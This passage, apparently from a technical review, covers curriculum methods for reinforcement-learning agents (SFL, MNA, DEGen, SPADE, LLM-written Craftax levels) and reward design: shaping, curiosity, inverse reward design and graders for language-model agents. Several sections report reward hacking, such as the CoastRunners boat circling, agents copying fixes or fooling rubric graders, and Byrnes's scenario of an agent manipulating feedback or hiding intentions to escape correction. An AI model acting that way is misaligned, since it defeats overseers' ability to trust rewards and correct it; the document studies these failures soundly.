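| Level | Success rate | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the agent never solves it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
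| Solved one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ most on solvable levels that the agent never solves. Regret is highest there because the agent has everything to learn, while learnability is zero because the agent's attempts never earn a reward to learn from. Learnability is much easier to measure, since it doesn't require knowing whether a level is solvable, but choosing levels by it never directly selects those the agent can't yet solve.

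The method is called Sampling for Learnability (SFL). With its default settings, the agent plays 5,000 random levels and the program keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 levels, half from this set and half new random ones, before the program builds a new set. Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL beat random sampling, PLR and ACCEL in four domains. In a version of JaxNav with several robots, the regret-based methods had failed to beat even random sampling.

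Their robustness test is also useful. They draw 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable, find the small percentage on which an agent does worst, and score the agent by having it play those levels again. The replay matters because some levels end up among the worst through bad luck.

Even with an exact measure of regret, a teacher may keep choosing mazes where the agent can only guess which way to turn, long after practice on them has stopped helping. Beukman and colleagues found that learning stalled in this way. The agent kept improving when trained with ReMiDi, an algorithm based on their refinement of minimax regret.

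Learnability has this problem too. An agent that guesses at a junction succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible learnability, 0.25. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) acknowledge the same weakness for levels whose outcome depends on chance. They suggest also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, since it won't change on a level that is pure luck.

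### A new estimate and larger mazes

Mead and colleagues returned to regret with a new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), which looks for moments when the agent was in a good position and lost it. Suppose the agent's network predicts a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze and 0.8 once the agent has picked up the key, but only 0.1 after it wanders off. If the maze involves no chance, another policy could repeat the same moves as far as the key and expect about 0.8 from there. The best achievable return is then at least about 0.8, and the agent has lost about 0.7 of it. In symbols, the estimate over n steps is

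$$\hat G^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le j \le n} X_j - X_n, \qquad X_j = \sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^j\, \hat V(o_j)$$

X_j is the reward from the first j steps plus the predicted return from then on. MNA takes a weighted average over different values of n, then averages over all the starting points in the attempt. It relies on the network's predictions, which may be too optimistic, so the researchers set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, this excludes impossible levels, but also solvable levels that the agent has never solved.

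They also built a teacher called DEGen, which creates a maze while the student explores it. The student sees a five-by-five patch of squares, and the teacher fills in each square just before it comes into view. The teacher can therefore get reward throughout the attempt, instead of a single score for a finished maze, and it doesn't fill in squares the student never sees. The table gives average success rates on held-out levels over eight runs.

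| Method | Plain mazes | Mazes with keys | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the mazes with keys, PLR with either older estimate did much worse than random sampling. MNA was the best estimate in both kinds of maze, but in Sokoban it lowered ACCEL's success rate from 51% to 21%. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC may work better where most solvable levels are already hard. SFL almost completely failed in Sokoban, possibly because it replaces its whole set of levels each time, while PLR can keep a rare useful level for as long as the level scores well.

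The researchers then trained agents in larger mazes with keys and tested them on the original set. With training mazes 17 squares wide, DEGen reached 78% and PLR with MNA reached 77%. At 21 squares, DEGen reached 80% and PLR only 43%, presumably because random sampling rarely produces a large maze that requires the key. But DEGen took about 26 hours on one graphics processor in the original mazes, compared with seven for PLR. Each method updated the agent the same number of times, so we don't know how PLR would have done with as much computing time.

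Two other designs change how the next level is chosen. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) arranges levels in a graph from easier to harder, and moves the agent along a path only once its average return passes a threshold. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) trains a teacher that observes the student's scores on a fixed set of levels. The teacher's reward is the student's total improvement, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven. Both papers report better results than ACCEL, but again in small domains such as mazes and a simulated two-legged walker.

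### Levels written as code

Craftax is a harder test because an agent has to learn many skills in the right order. Mitsides and colleagues trained agents there for two billion steps with several methods. Among the older methods, ordinary reinforcement learning that draws a new world for every episode did best, with an average return of 41.6. PLR and SFL, which choose among the game's random seeds, didn't beat it. A seed changes only the terrain. In every world the agent needs iron before it can make iron armor, so no choice of seed makes the later steps easier to practice.

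Their own method, Dreaming in Code, changes more than the terrain. Qwen3-235B, a language model, writes levels as Python programs that run on the Craftax engine. A program can give the agent equipment at the start, place a workbench nearby or weaken the monsters. Each cycle works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants, if any, it solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favors high learnability.
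2. The language model receives a description of the parent and the agent's success rates, and describes a new level.
3. It writes the code, and the agent plays briefly to check that the code runs.
4. The agent trains on a mixture of new levels, replayed levels and the real game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

Each level has its own goal, such as making iron armor and then surviving a fight. Reaching the goal earns a bonus of at least twice the agent's recent average return in the real game. Without such a bonus, the agent would ignore the goal and collect the easy rewards that Craftax gives for food and materials. The language model would then wrongly treat the level as too hard.

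In one sequence, the model first wrote an environment with a prebuilt workbench and plenty of materials. Once the agent was succeeding, the model wrote a variant without this help. Agents trained this way reached an average return of 48.6 over eight runs, 17% higher than with ordinary training. They made iron armor in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best older method. They also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while agents trained by other methods never did.

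| Version | Average return in Craftax |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Parent level chosen at random | 46.4 |
| 80-billion-parameter designer | 45.9 |
| 30-billion-parameter designer | 44.4 |
| Designer can change only the goal | 42.8 |
| Designer gets no information about the agent or parent level | 41.1 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where a language model that writes levels without information about the agent's performance brings no benefit over ordinary training. The fifth row suggests that most of the gain comes from changing the starting conditions and rules, since a new goal alone adds little.

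This is good evidence that adaptive levels can help in a complicated game, but it comes from one game, and the return is only about 21% of the maximum. Cornelisse's policy later reached 71% after ten times as many steps. The two results come from different training setups, so they don't show how much a curriculum would add to a run that long. Each new game also needs its own interface for the language model to change the rules.

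### A language model that designs its own training

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, apply similar ideas to language-model agents. One model plays both roles. As the designer, it reads a document sampled from a large collection and a record of earlier environments, then writes a new environment as a complete Python program, with its own rules and reward. It also writes a short hint. As the agent, the same model plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it. The designer's estimate of regret is

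$$\hat R(e) = \bar r(e \mid \text{hint}) - \bar r(e)$$

where r̄ is the agent's average return in environment e. The agent with a hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one generated task, the hint raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65, for an estimated regret of 0.35. If the hint makes no difference, the environment is probably too easy, too hard or broken.

In another task, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1 by nearly giving away the method. Estimated regret is at its maximum there, but an agent that always fails without the hint learns nothing from those attempts. Perhaps for this reason, regret makes up only 40% of the designer's reward in practice. The other 60% depends on whether the agent's success rate without the hint is close to the 40–60% range, which is much like rewarding learnability.

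Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their largest model, which had 30 billion parameters, on generated games for 400 rounds, then tested it on eight held-out benchmarks. For comparison, they trained one copy on a fixed set of environments that the same model had written beforehand, and another on RLVE, a collection of 400 hand-built environments whose difficulty adapts to the agent. Four of the benchmarks are categories of generated puzzles. Of the other four, two cover competition mathematics, one covers science and one covers programming. The table shows the average for each group.

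| Training | Puzzles | Mathematics, science and programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 62.2 |
| Fixed environments by the same model | 40.4 | 62.4 |
| RLVE | 46.3 | 59.8 |
| SPADE | 51.5 | 65.1 |

SPADE's gains extend well beyond mazes, but they are much larger on puzzles, which resemble the training games, than on the other benchmarks. The 2.9-point gain in the last column comes mostly from science and programming, with about one point on each mathematics test. This gain is still encouraging, because training on RLVE lowered the average on the same set of benchmarks.

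Other versions of the experiment help explain the result. Without documents, the designer wrote the same rotating maze 41 times in a row, and the average over all eight benchmarks was 53.5 instead of 58.3. Without the record of past environments, the average was 53.2. When the researchers removed both the record and the designer's training, it fell to 40.5, well below the untrained model's 50.2. A fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gave 53.0. These figures come from each version's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, so they are all somewhat too high. No version removes only the designer's training, so its separate effect is unknown.

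The researchers also trained the model on generated software tools, with tasks such as finding a record and updating it. Its score rose from 62.0 to 75.9 on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use over many steps, and from 49.0 to 52.6 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. But they did not train a copy on fixed tool environments for comparison, so these gains may come from practice with tools in general rather than from adapting the environments to the agent.

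Adaptation also remains wasteful. Late in training, the agent's success rate was between 20% and 80% in only about a third of SPADE's game environments. This waste matters more for language-model agents than for agents in mazes, because a single attempt at a long office task can take hours. SFL can play thousands of levels just to score them because its simulators are very fast.

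## Designing a reward for more than one environment

Every method for choosing levels assumes the levels already have a reward. In a single game, a designer can watch the agent and adjust its rewards until it behaves well, as Craftax's designers did. Nobody can do that by hand for hundreds of environments, so training a broadly capable agent requires a reward that works in many of them with little adjustment.

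### Paying only for success

The easiest reward to reuse across environments is a fixed amount for success and nothing for anything else. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned Go from a reward of 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The same method worked in chess and shogi. The designer only has to supply a test of success, and XLand's goal language supplies one automatically for each task. These rewards also share a scale, so no game dominates the average just because its designer awarded more points.

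The drawback is that an untrained agent may never earn the reward. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row with four options each time, a random agent succeeds about once in a million attempts. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from the goal, and rewarded it only for reaching the goal. The agent never got there in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from. AlphaZero avoided this problem by playing against itself, since one side usually wins even when both play badly.

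Language-model agents can succeed at many tasks when training starts, but every attempt at a hard task may fail. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) adds a bonus for partial progress when training agents that answer questions by searching. The main reward is the answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Progress in retrieving information adds at most 0.25, so attempts with equally bad answers can earn different rewards.

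The bonus is small enough that a perfect answer always earns more than a worthless one, but it can reverse the ranking of two partly correct answers. An answer with an F1 score of 0.5 and full retrieval progress earns 0.75, while one with an F1 score of 0.7 and no progress earns 0.70. The bonus is also harder to reuse in other environments than the F1 score, because an agent that edits spreadsheets would need a different measure of progress.

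### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers call such hints reward shaping, and a badly chosen hint can change what the agent should do. Suppose a track has four cells in a row: start, checkpoint, bend and goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted. The designer adds a reward of 1 each time the agent enters the checkpoint. Going straight to the goal now earns 11, but stepping back and forth between the start and the checkpoint earns 50.

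In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for each step from s to s′:

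$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with this bonus is also optimal without it, and the reverse. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses over an episode that ends in state s_{T+1}. Each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T+1}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

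If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which the agent can't affect because it doesn't choose where it starts. On the track, the potential could be 1 at the checkpoint and the bend, and 0 at the start and the goal.

| Behavior | Reward for the goal | Total with +1 per entry | Total with potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 10 + (1 + 0 − 1) = 10 |
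| Step back and forth for 100 steps | 0 | 0 + 50 = 50 | 0 + 50 × (1 − 1) = 0 |

The agent still gets a point for reaching the checkpoint, an early signal that it is heading the right way, but it loses the point when it turns back. With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop sum to zero.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus that depends on the step but doesn't have this form changes the best policy under some combination of rules and reward. This matters more with many environments than with one, because a designer can't check hundreds of them for loops that an agent could repeat to collect more reward.

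The theorem extends to a whole training distribution. Klassen notes that the bonus lowers every policy's return by the same Φ(s₀). A designer can therefore use a different potential on every level without changing how policies rank by average return. Regret doesn't change either, since the best achievable return falls by the same amount as the agent's. However, if the starting potential differs between levels, it can change how policies rank by their lowest return on any level.

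Finding a useful potential is harder than finding a safe one. The ideal is the best return achievable from each state, because the agent then needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew that would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is a rough estimate that relies on the rules of one game. Klassen gives two examples from Ng and colleagues. In the first, the agent crosses an open grid to the opposite corner, each step costs 1, and a move goes in the intended direction about 80% of the time. A good estimate is

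$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}$$

In the second environment, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. A potential based on distance to the goal would draw the agent past the flags, so the potential has to depend on how many flags it has collected. In a maze, straight-line distance would lead the agent into dead ends.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) helps explain why potentials transfer poorly between games. For several learning algorithms, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of the return from each action. The designer is therefore giving the agent prior knowledge of one game. If that knowledge is wrong in the next game, the theorem still guarantees that the bonus doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may take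 much longer to find it.

### Paying an agent for surprise

A designer can avoid writing hints by letting the agent generate its own reward. In the most studied version, known as curiosity, a second network predicts what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong. Burda and colleagues used the squared error

$$r_t = \big\lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

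Here x_t is the image at step t, a_t is the action, f is the predictor, and φ is a network that condenses the next image to a shorter list of numbers. Predicting raw images worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error. As the predictor improves, familiar places stop producing reward and the agent has to look elsewhere for it.

In 2018, the researchers tested curiosity in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, without showing the agents any game scores. They also hid the end of each episode, because in a game like Breakout an agent can score well just by learning to stay alive. The agents outscored random play in 70% of the Atari games when φ was a fixed random network, and in 75% when φ learned to identify which action had led from one image to the next. In a larger training run on Super Mario Bros., the agent discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents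 playing Pong against each other kept up rallies so long that they broke the game software.

Outscoring random play is a low standard, and in some games the curious agents scored worse than random. Their successes are also partly due to how games are designed. Burda and colleagues point out that designers tend to reward players for getting somewhere new, so seeking novelty often raises the score. Office work isn't designed to reward novelty, so an agent trained to seek surprise in a company's email account might get the most reward by sending strange messages, because it couldn't predict who would answer.

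Curiosity is more useful as a supplement to the reward for the goal. In the nine-room maze, agents that received both usually learned to reach the goal every time. Adding curiosity also helped in four of five Atari games with rare rewards. There is less evidence that it helps with transfer. Agents that had explored the first level of Super Mario Bros. out of curiosity had a head start on the second. On the third, which has a different color scheme, only agents with the learned version of φ benefited.

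The best-known failure of curiosity rewards is the "noisy TV" problem. In one experiment, a maze contained a television, and the agent had an action that changed the channel at random. No predictor can learn which channel comes next, so an agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by changing the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. A weak predictor or a restricted view can cause the same problem even in an environment with no randomness.

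Other methods try to reward the agent only for what it can still learn. Some later ones train several predictors on the same experience and reward the agent when their predictions disagree. After enough training, all the predictors should make the same average guess about a random channel, so the reward fades. Others, including some that predate the 2018 study, reward improvement in the predictions, which also stops once only randomness is left to predict. These methods make curiosity safer to use in unfamiliar environments, but the agent still needs another reward to learn which of its discoveries matter to people.

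### One simple reward in a rich world

Designing the reward carefully may be wasted effort if the environment matters much more. Silver and colleagues hypothesize that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximizing reward, and that a simple reward is enough to produce them if the environment is sufficiently complex. For example, a squirrel that minimizes its hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels. A kitchen robot that maximizes cleanliness needs language to predict the next mess and social skills to persuade children to make less mess.

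The hypothesis holds that abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them directly, and that many different rewards would produce similar abilities. This is stronger than the familiar claim that some reward exists for any behavior one can describe and check. If the hypothesis is true, a designer should spend the effort on rich environments and can choose almost any sensible goal.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that the paper offers repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. The complaint about evidence is a little unfair, since wins and losses alone were enough for AlphaZero to discover openings and learn when to play safe. But those abilities all help it win a single game. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the hypothesis concerns agents that are good at maximizing reward,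 "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", so its supporters could blame any failed experiment on the algorithm.

Results from Craftax suggest that the choice of reward matters a great deal with current algorithms, since agents avoided the dungeon under the flat reward, even though a perfect maximizer would have gone in. To support the hypothesis in a form that designers can use, researchers would need to train agents in one rich world on several unrelated simple rewards, one reward per agent, and then test them all in the same held-out environments. Similar abilities across the agents would support the hypothesis.

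### Whether one number can express the goal

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that maximizing reward may explain intelligence but deny that the reward can be a single number. They want agents to receive a vector, with a separate number for each objective, such as speed and safety. One of their arguments concerns weighted sums. Suppose a cleaning robot has three possible policies:

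| Policy | Speed | Quietness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Quiet | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 |

If the weights add up to 1, the compromise scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5. No choice of weights selects the compromise, even if it is what the owner wants. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single-number reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A designer could set the reward to the lower of the robot's two scores at the end of the episode, and the compromise would then get the highest reward.

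Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing goals is more relevant to breadth. They argue that an agent trained on one number combining speed and quietness has no basis for adapting when their relative importance changes, while an agent that learns about them separately can prioritize quietness as soon as a baby falls asleep. However, the XLand agents learned from a single number and still coped with new goals, because each goal was part of what they observed. Vamplew and colleagues would need to show that, for the same amount of training, agents with vector rewards adapt better than agents that receive the goal as an input.

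*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that Markov rewards, the standard kind, cannot express some tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. In the paper's simplest kind of task, the designer names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward has to give each of them a higher return than any other policy. If the state is just the agent's position on a grid, no Markov reward can express the task "always move in the same direction".

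A smaller example shows why. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. It should press different colors in the two rooms, and it doesn't matter which color goes where. Let the red and blue buttons give rewards R₁ and B₁ in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ in the second. Without discounting, which doesn't affect the argument, the two acceptable policies earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂ per round, while the two unacceptable ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. The earnings in each pair add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones.

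The designer can remove the difficulty by including the last button pressed in the state and rewarding the robot for changing color. XLand could not express "visit the red floor before the blue one" for a similar reason, and a record of past visits would fix that too. The designer can also use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of acceptable deterministic policies can be captured by some set of Markov rewards. In the button example, the designer could count red and blue presses separately and require enough of each.

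Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments and yet have no single reward that works in all of them, even when the environments share the same states and actions. An agent's return adds up the rewards for the states it visits, and changing an environment's rules changes how often the agent visits each state. If two routes should count as equally good, rewards that give them equal returns in one environment may favor one route in another environment where that route takes twice as many steps. Abel and colleagues conclude that the designer has to know which environment the agent will be in, but they provide an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward for a finite list of small environments whenever one exists.

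It is unclear how often this matters in practice. In experiments on small random environments, typically with four states and three actions, at least some of the sampled tasks were inexpressible in nearly every setting tested. But those tasks were random sets of policies, which few people would want. The result would worry designers more if someone found useful tasks that remain inexpressible even when the state includes the agent's history.

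### Rewards from measured consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes training agents on grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of their actions in the real world. Silver and Sutton, who also co-wrote *Reward is enough* four years earlier, object to training on what they call human prejudgment, in which an expert rates an action before anyone knows how it turns out. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. For example, an expert's opinion of a cake recipe is a prejudgment, while a report from somebody who ate the cake is grounded. Exam results could reward a language tutor, and measurements of tensile strength could reward an agent that designs materials.

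Silver and Sutton still think that one such signal might be enough to produce broad ability, but they concede that it doesn't obviously give users an agent they can direct. So they sketch a reward that changes with the user's request. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs the reward as a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results.

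The agent then learns to maximize the network's output, while user feedback adjusts the network toward combinations that leave users satisfied. A small amount of human feedback could therefore guide a lot of learning. This is an ambitious answer to the portability problem, since one learned function would replace a separate reward for every environment.

The paper reports no experiments with this scheme. Its main recent example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more. A formal proof system can check every step exactly, but nothing comparable exists for fitness. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals autonomously. They expect users to notice a bad reward and correct it step by step, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

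Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that future agents will learn mostly from experience but thinks this reward would make them dangerous. He first objects that an agent can raise any of the proposed signals in ways nobody wants. For example, it could strap the user's step counter to a paint shaker or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Such reward hacking is already common with simpler rewards. User feedback doesn't solve the problem, because a capable enough agent could pressure or manipulate people into giving good ratings. Byrnes also argues that adjusting the weights on even 100 signals would be useless if every combination leads to a bad outcome.

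Byrnes also doubts that people can keep correcting the reward. When an agent misbehaves now, researchers turn it off, change something and try again. He expects this to keep working, and to produce increasingly impressive agents, until an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it intends to do. Rewarding only short-term results might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

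The follow-up post, *Foom & Doom 2*, adds that reward functions are written in code instead of natural language. This point is weaker now that designers use language models as graders, as in SIMA 2. But the original post argues that a learned component inside the reward only changes how an agent can exploit it.

Byrnes asks Silver and Sutton to write their reward function in pseudocode so that others can look for flaws. They would also need to train agents with it and show that user feedback corrects mistakes in environments the designers did not anticipate, including some where the agent can influence the feedback. Byrnes shows by example that individual signals can go wrong, but not that every combination does. He would need to show that more capable agents exploit a concrete version of the scheme faster than users can correct it. Success with today's agents would not refute him, because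 he predicts that the method will work until agents become much better at planning.

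## Why a reward can fail outside the setting it was designed for

A step counter measures exercise fairly well while it is on someone's wrist, which is the only situation its designer considered. Byrnes imagines an agent strapping one to a paint shaker. The agent is still rewarded for steps in the same way, but the step count no longer measures exercise.

Rewards often fail in this way. A designer wants something hard to measure, picks something measurable that goes along with it, and confirms that the two go together in the situations that come to mind. This check carries no reliable information about any other situation. In the corridor with a door, suppose the program that gives the reward recognizes the door by its brown color. On every training level it gives the reward exactly when it should, so no amount of testing there can reveal the mistake. If someone leaves a brown crate in the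 corridor, the agent earns 1 for walking up to the crate. (An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, but here the reward itself is wrong.)

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat its reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognize those and bases the reward on its output. The robot then encounters lava, which the classifier was never trained on, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary. If the classifier labels the lava as dirt, the robot will drive into it.

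The method describes a route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many grass cells it crosses, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. The designer intends weights w* but writes down weights w̃, after considering only the training environment M̃. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behavior, by their own intended standard, in the training environment:

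$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of a robot that follows the written reward in M̃, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the intended ones:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

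P(w) is the robot's belief before it gets the written reward, and Z̃(w) is the sum of the exponential term over every reward the designer could have written.

No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava count is zero whatever reward the designer wrote. The weight on lava is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and the denominator, so it drops out. The robot can therefore learn something about grass from the written reward but nothing about lava, even if the reward includes an explicit number for lava.

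Suppose each cell on a route gives a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to a lava cell giving an extra reward of −20, 0 or +20. The designer specified 0 for this extra reward. In the new environment, the robot can take a short route of four cells, one of them lava, or a long route of eight dirt cells.

| Intended extra reward for lava | Eight-cell route in training | Short route through lava | Long route around it |
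|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −8 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −8 | −4 | −8 |
| +20 | −8 | 16 | −8 |

The training column is the same in every row, so training can't distinguish between the three possibilities. A robot that takes the written reward literally chooses the short route, because −4 is better than −8. A robot that averages over the possibilities does the same, since the average is also −4. To avoid the short route, the robot has to be cautious as well as uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here is the long one. They acknowledge that the robot will also walk around a giant pot of gold if it has never come across one.

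"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method on grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, while the test maps had 5% lava. Robots using inverse reward design drove into lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in the test, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other. The robot using inverse reward design went to the target that both sensors recognized. Results were weaker when the robot relied on a classifier's labels, because the classifier sometimes labeled lava as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

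Finding Z̃(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward the designer might have written, which means solving a planning problem for each one. The researchers therefore used approximations. One samples a limited number of possible rewards. Another treats the robot's training behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it, with β as the number of demonstrations. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding 100 to every outcome under one set of weights changes no preference under those weights but can stop them from ever being the worst case.

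The assumptions are just as demanding. The robot must know which environment the designer had in mind and, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, which rewards the designer was choosing from and how an agent would act under each. The intended reward must be close to a weighted sum of the available features. The designer's mistakes must also be random, but real designers presumably forget the same sorts of things repeatedly. These conditions are probably unrealistic for an agent that edits spreadsheets.

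Designers should record where they have checked a reward, and check it in more environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on this idea. The designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method infers one intended reward from all of them. The paper reports that this takes designers less work and performs better overall. Each added environment can provide evidence about features missing from the others, but a feature missing from all of them remains unknown.

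### A boat race without a finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of a faulty reward. Most people would say the goal of the video game CoastRunners is to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect racing and included the game in an internal benchmark.

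The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat hits them. It drove in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that is not potential-based, so the shaping theorem does not rule out such loops.

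The agent's behavior was new, but the game and the course were the same. Among people trying to win a race, the score probably goes along with racing well, but it doesn't for a player that isn't trying to win. A reward can therefore fail in the environment it was written for, once an agent gets good enough to reach situations nobody had considered.

Inverse reward design would not have helped here if the agent had treated this course as the designer's training environment. The method assumes that the written reward produces good behavior in the training environment, so the circling would have counted as evidence that OpenAI wanted the boat to go in circles. The method works only when designers have observed, or correctly predicted, the behavior their reward produces in that environment.

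### How graders assign reward to language-model agents

A language-model agent has no game score, so a grader decides whether its work earns reward. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at companies that build training environments and at AI laboratories. The graders they describe mostly work in one of three ways:

- A program runs tests. To reward a bug fix, for instance, it checks that tests which failed before now pass.
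- A program compares the result with a known answer, such as a growth rate or a finished pivot table.
- A language model judges the work against a rubric, a list of what good work should include.

The interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked". This remained a top priority even though models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year.

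Many graders check only the final result of an attempt, not how the agent reached it. In a coding task built from a real project's history, the repository may still contain the later version that fixed the bug. An agent can copy that fix and pass every test. It might also find the solution online. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. Tests also capture only part of what makes work good. As one interviewee pointed out, many solutions pass the same tests, and some involve much better engineering decisions than others.

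Rubrics cover more of what people care about, but an agent can learn to satisfy the grader without meeting the rubric's requirements. If a rubric requires evidence for each claim in a report, a model acting as judge may accept invented evidence that looks right. In SIMA 2's training, the same grader supplied both the reward and the scores, so higher scores may similarly reflect, in part, that the agent learned to satisfy that grader.

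Hard tasks make the problem worse. Several interviewees wanted an agent to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it always fails. Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 on only one of 64 attempts, and it cheated on that one. The average reward is 1/64, so the cheating attempt gets an advantage of about 0.98 and every honest attempt gets about −0.02 (before any rescaling). The update makes cheating more likely and everything else slightly less likely. If the task is impossible to do honestly, the agent can only learn to cheat from it. It is therefore worth paying for a "blind solve", in which a person attempts the task without being shown the solution, to check that it can be done honestly.

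Money and management matter too. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and one said that checking a task for reward hacking takes "many many iterations". Companies need many tasks, and supervising people who can write good ones is harder than finding them. One laboratory researcher complained that people had used AI to quickly produce buggy copies of websites that were useless for training.

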